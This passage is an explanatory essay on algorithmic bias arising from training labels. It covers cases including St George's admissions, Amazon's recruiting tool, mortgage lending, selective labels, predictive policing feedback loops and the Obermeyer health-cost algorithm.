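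Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission, which found it guilty of discrimination. A minister told Parliament that the school "accepts that the allegations of bias are proven" (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988).

In *A blot on the profession*, a medical journal editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) report that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or race. They stress that the program added no new bias and only reflected the bias already in the system. That is broadly right, though 90 to 95% agreement with human decisions leaves room for some difference, and the figure does not show which applicants the disagreements affected.

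Staff had noticed the rules about names and birthplaces in an earlier internal review. Franglen assured the reviewers that the rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. The rules did come from that data, so they reproduced the bias in past admissions decisions.

St George's was probably not the most biased medical school in London. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. But it had written its preferences down as rules, which gave investigators much more evidence than a panel with the same preferences left elsewhere.

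### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is more famous than St George's program, but there is less public evidence about it, and most of that comes from five people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. Dastin (2018) reports in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that a team began building the tool in 2014 to rate job candidates from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and places, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years. Most of those résumés came from men.

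By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring system did not rate candidates for technical jobs neutrally between men and women. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". Amazon made the system neutral towards the terms it had found, but had no guarantee that the system would not use others among its 50,000 terms as proxies for gender.

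A shortage of women's résumés does not by itself explain the penalty. Suppose 900 résumés came from men and 100 from women, and Amazon had hired 10% of each. A résumé containing the word "women's" would then have had the same chance as any other, and nothing in the data would have led the models to mark it down. For the models to penalize the word, résumés containing it must have had worse labels, or women must have made up a smaller share of the examples of good candidates than of the examples they were compared with. Dastin does not report what the label was. The models probably copied past hiring decisions, but nobody has established this.

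The tool also often recommended unqualified people of either sex, and Reuters' sources said Amazon shut the project down when the results were almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included training its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions" (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies all the allegations. The settlement replaced a lawsuit and contains no admission, so unlike the St George's case, the case produced no finding.

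The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's agreement with Earnest, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes two ways human judgment entered the company's student loan models. The model for refinancing loans began as a scorecard. People chose its features and how much each should count, and according to the state they had no firm procedure for checking whether those features predicted default. The state also alleges that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its decisions on refinancing applicants, using those decisions as the right answer.

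The state says that until 2018, the Earnest staff who assessed applications could in practice override the model on both approval and price. It also says Earnest had no written policy for these exceptions and no practice of recording them. The company gave staff a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to balance them. According to the state, staff could offer better terms to somebody with a job at a top law firm, and two applicants in similar financial circumstances sometimes got different results.

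Arbitrary decisions are not necessarily biased against a group. If staff refuse one deserving applicant in ten at random, the labels contain errors, but the recorded approval rate falls by the same proportion in every group. A model that averages over many such decisions may be more consistent than the people it copies. A group is harmed when the errors fall on it more often than on others. The state's clearest allegation of such harm concerns the average default rate at the applicant's college, a feature Earnest used in its refinancing model until September 2017. The state says this feature penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The document contains no comparison between groups for the copied decisions, but the state alleges that Earnest never tested its models for such differences.

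Under the settlement, Earnest has to run such tests every year. It must also keep the model's prediction and the final decision for each application, along with the repayment history of the loans it makes. The company could use those records to check at least some of its decisions against whether borrowers repaid.

### What the mortgage records show

In the mortgage example, Magerman blamed both lenders who refused qualified applicants and an economy that left others more likely to default. American lenders report their decisions to the government, so researchers can estimate how much of the gap in approvals comes from lenders treating similar applicants differently.

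*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) uses confidential data on mortgage applications. The 2024 working paper covers nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 18% of applications from Black applicants and 8% from white applicants, a gap of about 9 percentage points before the rates are rounded. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo then compared increasingly similar applicants.

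| Applicants compared | Gap between Black and white refusal rates |
|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 points |
| Same recommendation from the government programs' software | 4.3 points |
| Also similar in credit score, debts, income, size of loan and other recorded facts | 2 points |

The software in the second row assesses loans for government-backed mortgage programs and is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. Lenders do not have to follow its recommendations, and many set stricter standards. Even if lenders had always followed the recommendations, the gap would still have been about 9 points, because Black applicants had credit scores about 40 points lower on average and tended to have more debt.

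In the closest comparison, the unexplained gap was 1.4 percentage points for Asian applicants and 1 point for Hispanic applicants. An influential study by Munnell and colleagues of lending in the early 1990s had found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

Even the remaining 1 to 2 points may overstate unequal treatment. Bhutta and colleagues ranked the 100 largest lenders by how readily they refused white applicants with a given set of recorded facts. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps, and the least strict had gaps close to zero. One would expect this pattern if minority applicants more often fell short on something missing from the data, such as savings. But for each of the three minority groups, at least ten of the 100 lenders had an unexplained gap of 4 points or more, well above the average.

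A model trained on these decisions would therefore learn mainly to refuse people with low credit scores and high debts. It would learn much less from lenders treating similar applicants differently, though a model trained on decisions from the early 1990s might have learned a good deal from this. The evidence on recent American mortgages points more to unequal circumstances than to lenders refusing qualified applicants.

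Lending records can show a racial gap in interest rates even where they show none in refusals. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) studied loans on which someone other than the lender had guaranteed the credit risk. If two borrowers with such loans have the same credit score and the same size of loan relative to the house, a higher interest rate for one of them cannot be payment for extra risk. According to *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the 2019 version, lenders who met applicants face to face refused minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Yet Black and Latino borrowers paid more with both kinds of lender. On loans to buy a house, they paid 0.079 percentage points more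 on average, or about $158 a year on a $200,000 loan, and 0.053 points more at algorithmic lenders. In the 2022 version, the price gap at algorithmic lenders was about the same as at other lenders for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big government-sponsored mortgage companies.

The price gap can arise even if the system isn't copying a prejudiced clerk. The researchers suggest that lenders charge more where they have little competition, or to people who are unlikely to compare offers. A pricing system built to raise profits could learn to do this from accurate records. It would then serve what Magerman calls the corporate goal at the expense of the societal one.

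Bhutta and colleagues object that Bartlett's team estimated the gap in refusals without accounting for credit scores. In their own data, they found no clear sign that unexplained refusals were rarer at online lenders, and they put the unexplained difference in interest rates at only 0.01 to 0.02 points.

Neither study can show whether the risk factors themselves reflect past injustice, because both compare people with the same risk factors. For example, a woman might lose her job because her employer discriminates against her, fall behind on her credit card, and see her credit score drop by 40 points. If a bank then treats her mortgage application like any other from someone with that score, a study that compares her with those applicants will correctly find no discrimination by the bank. The comparison leaves out her employer's discrimination because it matches people by credit score. Bhutta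 and colleagues give a similar example and limit their question to the harm that lenders add.

### A wrong record and an unequal situation

The woman's file is accurate, since she did miss the payments, and she may be more likely to miss others. The files of the deserving Group B applicants whom the clerks refused are false, at least if the bank takes "refused" to mean "would not repay". Both kinds of file can lower a group's approval rate by the same amount. Here are two ways Group B could end up with a recorded approval rate of 48% while Group A has 60%.

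| Per 100 applicants in Group B | The clerks refused people who would repay | Fewer people can afford the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the records | 48 | 48 |
| Would repay | 60 | 48 |
| Fewest failed loans if the bank approves 60 | 0 | 12 |

A model trained on either set of decisions gives Group B a score of 0.48, so with a threshold of 0.50 the bank refuses everyone in the group. The two cases need different remedies. In the first case, the bank can correct the labels, ask other assessors to judge the old applications without seeing names, or train on repayment instead of the clerks' decisions, although it knows repayment only for people it approved. Regulators can also penalise the bank. These measures make the system both fairer and more accurate, so a bank that wants good loans has no reason to resist them.

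In the second case the labels are correct, so relabelling 12 refusals as approvals would lead to 12 failed loans. A remedy that avoids those losses has to change the circumstances that the applicants' files record. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that stricter enforcement against lenders can do little more to narrow the gap in refusals. They suggest better credit records and financial education, which seem modest remedies if discrimination by employers is part of the cause. They also question whether lenders need stricter standards than those in the government programs' software when the government carries most of the risk. Stricter standards can exclude more minority applicants even if every lender applies them equally.

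Nobody can tell from the decisions alone which case the bank is in. Collier's experiment at St George's was good evidence of the first kind of fault, because he changed only the applicant's sex and ethnicity and the score changed. He left the grades as they were, so the experiment could not have detected an unequal situation, such as worse schools leading to lower grades.

Software can find some false labels. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) relabelled a fifth of the handwritten 9s in a training set as 4s. They then calculated how much each training image had contributed to the model's mistakes on test images. With one cut-off, this method caught almost 90% of the false labels and flagged only 0.4% of the others. But it needed test images with reliable labels to identify the mistakes. A bank that tests its model against past decisions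 lacks such labels, because its test files count a wrongly refused applicant as a correct refusal.

Fairness checks have the same weakness. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that most fairness constraints assume the labels are true. If the bank calculates a true positive rate from its clerks' decisions, it counts only 48 of the 60 deserving people in Group B. It could then report equal rates for both groups while continuing to refuse the other 12.

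Over time, a wrong decision can also create real inequality. If a clerk wrongly refused a family a mortgage in 1990, the family may have kept renting and built no home equity. When the children apply for a mortgage thirty years later, their file correctly shows small savings. Correcting the 1990 label would improve a model trained on decisions from 1990, but it would not increase the children's savings.

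## Outcomes recorded only for people who were approved or checked

A bank that distrusts its clerks' decisions can use repayment as the label instead, but it can observe repayment only for people the clerks approved. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) calls outcomes selective labels when people can observe them only because of an earlier human decision. Its example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge released that defendant. Similarly, employers see the work only of people they hired, and when Amsterdam trained a welfare-fraud model on past investigations, it had outcomes only for people its staff had chosen to check.

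Selective labels can give a false picture of a group even when every label is accurate. The bank may have recorded every repayment correctly, but the borrowers in its records are not typical of the people who applied.

### How prejudice can make a group look better

Suppose 100 people from Group A and 100 from Group B apply for loans, and all 200 have identical files. Half of each group have stable jobs, which the files don't show but the loan officer hears about in the interview. People with stable jobs repay 90% of the time and the others 50%, so 70% of each group would repay. The officer approves everyone in Group A but only those in Group B who have stable jobs.

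The bank's records then show 70 repayments from 100 loans (70%) in Group A, and 45 from 50 (90%) in Group B. Group B looks like the better risk because the officer held its members to a higher standard. If a model can distinguish the groups, what it learns from these records depends on the label.

| What the model learns to predict | Score for Group A | Score for Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, using approved applicants only | 0.70 | 0.90 |
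| The officer's decision, using all applicants | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Repayment, using all applicants and counting refusals as defaults | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The model favours Group B when trained on repayment but, like the officer, favours Group A when trained on approvals. Counting the 50 refusals as defaults would fill the gaps in the file with defaults that never happened.

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call the result in the top row bias reversal and the results in the other two rows bias inheritance. They proved that when a model learns from outcomes among selected people, more prejudice against a group makes the model more favourable to it, or at least no less favourable. This is because the average outcome among approved people equals the average for everyone with the same file, plus an extra amount due to information the officer had that was not in the file. The extra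 is zero in Group A, where the officer approved everyone, and 20 points in Group B. A stricter officer approves only people with more in their favour, so the extra grows.

The proof needs several conditions. The officer must have useful information that isn't in the data. If the officer had refused half of Group B at random, the recorded repayment rate would have been about 70% in both groups. The officer's prejudice must also consist of applying a different threshold to one group. Rambachan and Roth note that discrimination based on stereotypes, or on less accurate judgments about one group, may have different effects. Repayment must be recorded without bias. Finally, the model must be able to distinguish the groups, either directly or through proxies. If it can't, everyone in the example gets the pooled score of 115 out of 150, or 0.77.

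Police searches fit the same theory, except that prejudice produces more records of a group instead of fewer. Officers who need less suspicion to search Black pedestrians will find contraband on a smaller share of those they search, so a model trained on what the searches found will rate Black pedestrians as lower risk. Rambachan and Roth tested this on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model, then discarded the results of some searches to imitate officers with different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice grew, the model placed fewer African Americans in the higher-risk half of pedestrians when it was trained on contraband found, and more when it was trained on the decision to search. Because Rambachan and Roth wrote the rule that the simulated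 officers followed, the exercise cannot show how often prejudice has this effect in real searches.

Bias reversal also does not make a model fair. The theorem only compares what a model learns from a more prejudiced officer with what it would learn from a less prejudiced one. In the loan example, the score of 0.90 for Group B is too high. If the bank relied on it and lent to all 100 people in Group B, 30 would default instead of the predicted 10, which would hurt those borrowers as well as the bank. The theorem also works in the other direction. If an officer holds a group to a lower standard for approval, a model trained on repayment may learn to give that group lower scores.

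### Testing a system when half the answers are missing

Selective labels affect testing as well as training. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for testing a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

Suppose the bank wants to compare the two groups' true positive rates, meaning the share approved among people who would repay. The officer approved all 70 such people in Group A and 45 of the 70 in Group B, so the actual rates are 100% and 64%. But the bank knows who repays only among the people it approved. Everyone in that data was approved, so the bank calculates a rate of 100% for both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a test restricted to accepted people always finds a gap of zero on this measure, no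 matter whom the officer rejected.

The bank could use a model to predict whether the refused applicants would have repaid, and include those predictions in the test. Valdrighi and colleagues worked out how far this distorts a comparison between groups. For the share of each group that would repay, the formula is:

measured gap = true gap + (r_B × e_B) − (r_A × e_A)

Here r is the share of a group that the bank refuses, and e is the average amount by which the model overestimates repayment among those people. In the example, the model gives refused applicants in Group B a score of 0.90, although only half would repay, so e_B is 0.40. The bank refused half of Group B, so r_B is 0.50, and it refused nobody in Group A. The measured gap is therefore 0.50 × 0.40, or 20 points in Group B's favour, although the true gap is zero. The bank can also narrow the measured gap by changing whom it refuses,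 without changing the true gap.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use a different method, called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 of 100. A researcher takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the 10 that a model rates as riskiest, and compares how many of the remaining 80 failed to return to court with how many of the strict judge's 80 did. All these outcomes were observed, so the researcher doesn't have to guess any of them. The comparison works only if both judges received similar defendants, as they would if the court assigned cases at random, and it provides no information about the 10 people the lenient judge kept in jail.

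### How mistakes last or fade

A system that decides who is approved or checked next also determines which outcomes it will learn from. Recorded outcomes tend to correct overestimates that lead to an approval or a check, but underestimates may persist because no outcome is recorded for the people passed over.

Suppose the bank approves scores above 0.75. It lends to the next 100 applicants from Group B because their score is 0.90, and 70 repay. The recorded repayment rate falls to 77% (115 of 150 loans). After another 100 loans it falls to 74% (185 of 250), and the bank stops lending to the group, having lost money before the new records corrected its mistake.

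Suppose 80% of a group would repay, but by bad luck only 14 of the first 20 borrowers did. The group's score is 0.70, so the bank refuses the next applicants. Because it makes no new loans to the group, it gets no new evidence, and the score stays at 0.70 however many good applicants the bank turns away.

### Predictive policing in Oakland

Police forces that use software to decide where to patrol have a similar problem. The software learns from crime records, and officers add to the records for the places they visit. (Whether arrests are a good stand-in for crime in the first place belongs to the next section.)

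In the best-known study of this loop, *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac used an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold such software to American police. PredPol borrowed the method from earthquake research. Each recorded crime raises the predicted crime rate at that place for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The software uses the type, place and time of past crimes, but not anyone's race.

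Lum and Isaac ran a predictive policing algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. In 2010, two largely non-white, low-income areas of the city had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. Lum and Isaac also estimated where drug use took place by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics, and found that it was spread fairly evenly. The algorithm picked places for extra patrols for every day of 2011. Its choices would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

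They then simulated feedback by assuming that extra patrols would find 20% more crime wherever they went. As they added these crimes to the data each day, the predicted crime rate in targeted places exceeded the rate elsewhere by a growing margin.

Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and that the survey-based estimate places drug use at people's homes, though people also take drugs elsewhere. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that drug crime was chosen because police records could be compared with health surveys, and that the feedback result does not depend on the survey. That reply seems right, but the feedback result does depend on the 20%, which was assumed rather than measured. The Markup (2021) notes that the study used none of the predictions PredPol made for its customers, and that there are few independent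 studies of such software because the companies have not released their raw data. So the Oakland study is good evidence of what the algorithm would do with those records, but weaker evidence of what happened in any city that bought the software.

### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a simple model of a town with two districts, East and West, and one police officer. An urn holds red balls for East and black balls for West, in proportion to the crimes on record in each.

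1. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour.
2. If the officer comes across a crime, one more ball of that colour goes into the urn.
3. If not, the urn stays as it was.

Even if both districts have the same crime rate, the urn's final mix is a matter of chance and need not be half red and half black. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share of red from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After a few early finds in East, the officer goes there more often and finds more crime there, and never collects enough evidence from West to discover that the crime rates are equal.

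If the rates differ, the district with more crime gets a growing share of the balls in the urn. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a day in West and an 11% chance in East, and red balls stand for East. When the urn is 50% red, 52.4% of new balls are red. When it is 60% red, 62.3% of new balls are. The percentage of red is always higher among new balls than among those already in the urn, so the urn keeps getting redder. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to East.

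With rates of 10% and 11%, and no early luck on either side, an urn that began with one ball of each colour would need tens of billions of recorded crimes to become 90% red. In a real town, the initial records and early chance would matter far more than the one-point difference. The effect is much quicker when the gap is wider and old records are discarded. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed after every round. In proportion to crime, the district with more incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days it came to receive all of them.

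Police also learn of crimes from residents, who can report them even in a district with no officer present. When reports and officers' own finds count equally, and both reflect the true crime rate, the runaway effect largely goes away. In the example with 10% and 11%, the paper's formula gives East 53.6% of patrols, compared with a correct share of 52.4%. The busier of the two Oakland districts would get about 60% instead of 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues stress that some error always remains. The formula suggests that the danger is greatest for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug possession, and smaller for those that victims report. It is less reassuring where residents of some districts distrust the police and report less.

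### Correcting the records

One correction is to discard some of the crimes the officer finds. If the officer spends 90% of days in East and 10% in West, the town drops 90% of the crimes found in East and 10% of those found in West. Over 1,000 days with a crime rate of 10% in both districts, the officer finds 90 crimes in East and 10 in West. The town keeps 9 from each, so its records correctly show equal crime rates.

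Reweighting would serve the same purpose. The police could keep all 100 records and count each one from West nine times as heavily as each one from East. Survey statisticians similarly give more weight to respondents who were unlikely to be interviewed.

A police force can use this method on a commercial product without access to the program, because it filters only the data going in. When Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's algorithm 300 times on a simulated year, its patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level. With filtered data, the shares varied around the right level but were still noisy. Some noise is unavoidable because filtering discards so many records, 82 of 100 in the example above. The method also fails for a district the officer never visits, because weighting cannot make up for having no records.

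The correction accounts for how often officers visit a place, but not for what they do there. If officers in East stop everyone on the street and officers in West stay in their cars, the records will still exaggerate crime in East. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers find crime at its true rate in both districts, though they acknowledge considerable evidence against this. Their model also holds crime rates fixed, so it leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols.

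### Approving people in order to learn about them

The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the people the system would otherwise refuse. Suppose the bank lends to 10 randomly chosen applicants from the 50 refused in Group B, and 5 repay. Each of the 10 represents five refused people, so the bank estimates that 25 of the 50 would have repaid. Adding the 45 known repayments gives 70 of the 100 applicants, or 70%, which is the correct figure and requires no assumption about the loan officer.

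But the bank now has five more bad loans, and with only ten borrowers, three or seven could easily have repaid instead, which would have put its estimate at 60% or 80%. A more reliable estimate requires more loans and therefore more defaults. A police force can send some patrols to randomly chosen districts at modest cost, and an employer loses only some staff time by interviewing a few extra people. But a court that released defendants at random would put other people's safety at risk, so bail researchers rely on differences between judges.

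Choosing whom to try can make the experiment cheaper. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants from their résumés, so the company never learned how those people would have done in an interview.

Li and colleagues compared two ways of choosing whom to interview. An ordinary model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. An exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

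score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose records are unusual compared with the training data. An applicant with a predicted chance of 10% and an uncertainty of 2 points scores about 14, while one with a predicted chance of 8% and an uncertainty of 5 points scores about 18 and gets the interview. Once the company has interviewed enough people like the second applicant, the uncertainty and the bonus both shrink. If those people turn out to be weaker candidates, the model will stop selecting them.

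The researchers trained both models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then applied the models to applications from January 2018 to April 2019, adding new results after every 100 applicants.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

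About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The ordinary model found better candidates than the recruiters did, but the Black and Hispanic share of those it chose was only about a third of that level. The exploring model raised the share well above that among applicants, without a diversity target. It produced 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary model. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and sex from its features, the exploring model still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

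The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the company never used either. Most of the people the models chose had not had an interview, so Li and colleagues inferred their results from similar applicants who had. This works only if the recruiters knew nothing important that was missing from the data. The assumption is plausible here, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the standard form, though they could see which university someone had attended. The researchers could also check the assumption, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones. This suggests that recruiters knew little that was missing from the data, so the kind of reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe would be unlikely at this company.

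A live test might also turn out differently because the exploring model could learn only from people whom both it and the recruiters had selected, so it received fewer results than it would in actual use. The recorded outcome, "hired", was also a decision by managers, who may have had prejudices of their own.

### Living with a range

If nobody will pay for experiments, the bank can still report the range of repayment rates consistent with its records. Of 100 applicants in Group B, 45 repaid, 5 defaulted and 50 never got a loan. The share who would repay is between 45%, if all the refused applicants would have defaulted, and 95%, if all would have repaid. Group A's rate of 70% falls within that range, so the bank cannot tell from its records which group is the better risk. If it assumes that the people it refused were no better than those it approved, the range narrows to between 45% and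 90%, which still includes Group A's rate.

A range is sometimes enough to choose between systems. In an October draft, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) give a test of whether an existing algorithm could be the best available trade-off between accuracy and equal approval rates. If it could not be, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and keeps approval rates at least as equal, whatever the missing outcomes are. This could matter in American employment law, under which an employer may have to give up a selection method if a less discriminatory one would serve its purposes. The researchers get single figures instead of ranges only by assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, those selected and those refused would have had the same outcomes. That assumption fails in the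 example of the officer who asked about jobs. Liu and colleagues have not yet published applications to real data.

Predictions can also change how people behave. If a lender rewards applicants for having few credit cards, some will cancel cards, whether or not this makes them more likely to repay. Earlier theory showed that, under certain conditions, a lender who keeps retraining on new data will arrive at a model that fits the behaviour it causes, but this assumed that the lender sees everyone's outcome.

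Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how badly retraining a lending model can fail when it uses only approved applicants' outcomes. In their example, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten are of one type and one in ten of another, and the model is so simple that raising one type's score lowers the other's. With everyone's outcomes, the best this model can do is give both types a score of 0.5. But suppose the lender starts by accepting only the rarer type. They all repay, so retraining raises their score as high as the model allows and lowers the other type's. The lender becomes increasingly certain that it should refuse 90% of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid. The example is deliberately extreme, but nobody in it changes their behaviour, so it shows that selective labels alone are enough to cause the failure.

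In their remedy, the lender sets a lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment for each refused applicant, and the model learns to perform well even if the true chances are the least favorable ones within those ranges. Valdrighi and colleagues proved a limit on how much the result of one round of this training can differ from what the lender would have learned from complete outcomes. The limit gets tighter as the lender refuses fewer people or narrows the ranges. In lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as training on complete outcomes. However, if the lender knows nothing about the people it refuses, the only safe range is 0 to 1, which gives the weakest guarantee.

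Their work on long-term fairness instead has the system approve people partly to learn about them. In partly simulated settings, this system came close to the fairness and performance of one that knew every outcome. That theory assumes decisions depend only on recorded facts, which is reasonable once a model makes every decision from the file alone. The assumption doesn't hold for records from the years when loan officers interviewed applicants, which are often what a lender has when it trains its first model.

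## A measurable target in place of the real goal

Complete and accurate outcome data can still mislead a system if it measures something other than what the user wants to know. For example, a hospital may want to find the patients who most need extra care but have no record of need, so it might train a model to predict the recorded cost of each patient's treatment instead. Cost is then a proxy target, a measurable label that stands in for the real goal. Chatbot makers do something similar when they use thumbs-up ratings as a proxy for helpfulness.

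The loan clerks' decisions were also a proxy target, and some of them were mistakes. But a proxy target can cause harm even if every recorded value is correct.

### Two equally sick patients

Suppose Ann and Beth have the same four chronic illnesses, equally severe. Ann has a car and paid sick leave, so she sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $10,000 a year. Beth works hourly shifts and lives two bus rides from the clinic, so she misses appointments, and her care costs $8,000.

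A model correctly predicts costs of $10,000 for Ann and $8,000 for Beth. If the hospital offers a dedicated nurse to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, Ann gets one and Beth does not. Beth's care costs $2,000 per illness, so she would need a fifth illness to qualify. A more accurate cost model would not help her, because the prediction is already correct.

### The health algorithm that predicted cost

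In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this pattern in a commercial product that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as a team of nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

The team studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. It did not use race as a feature. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

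At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Medical tests also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with equal scores.

Yet the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The disparity arose because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were just as ill. For the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient's care cost $1,801 less per year than a White patient's. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes including poor transport, difficulty getting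 time off work, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, so a system working from the previous year's claims would probably fall short of 46.5%.

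Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically selected, so the algorithm appeared to favour them. But they were also sicker on average, with 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients. Requiring equal selection rates would have cut their share of places to 11.9%.

### What changing the target did

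Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the same patients, using the same features and method but a different label for each. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
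| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others. A developer could have defended any of the three labels, although the Black share of the group nearly doubled from the first label to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The 84% refers to excess illness at equal scores, not to the gap between 17.7% and 46.5%.

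Doctors' judgment corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who eventually joined the program, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores, the share would have been 26.9%.

Cost was a convenient label. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost summarises a person's health needs efficiently, exists in many data sets and requires no cleaning. It was also partly the right goal, since the program was meant to save money. But such programs mainly prevent medical crises, and they increase some other costs, such as home care.

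The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It counts a mild condition the same as a severe one, and it misses undiagnosed illnesses, which may be more common among people like Beth. Hospitals also assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the program, but a patient with six advanced illnesses might gain less from a nurse's help than someone with two that are still manageable.

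### Arrests in place of offences

Courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the scores usually predict another arrest, because nobody records every offence. In Oakland, drug arrests were concentrated in a few areas even though estimated drug use was not. Some researchers considered arrests for violent crime a safer label, since police have less discretion in making them.

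In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) compared arrest rates by the offender's race in about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was large for assault and robbery and small for murder and rape.

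Most of the gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders came from differences between places. In Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, police made arrests in 26% of simple assaults. In Nashville, where 57% of the offenders were Black, they made arrests in 54%. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. If half of all released defendants in each city committed another assault, the records would show 13% rearrested in Memphis and 27% in Nashville. A model trained on those records would rate Memphis defendants as about half as dangerous as Nashville defendants.

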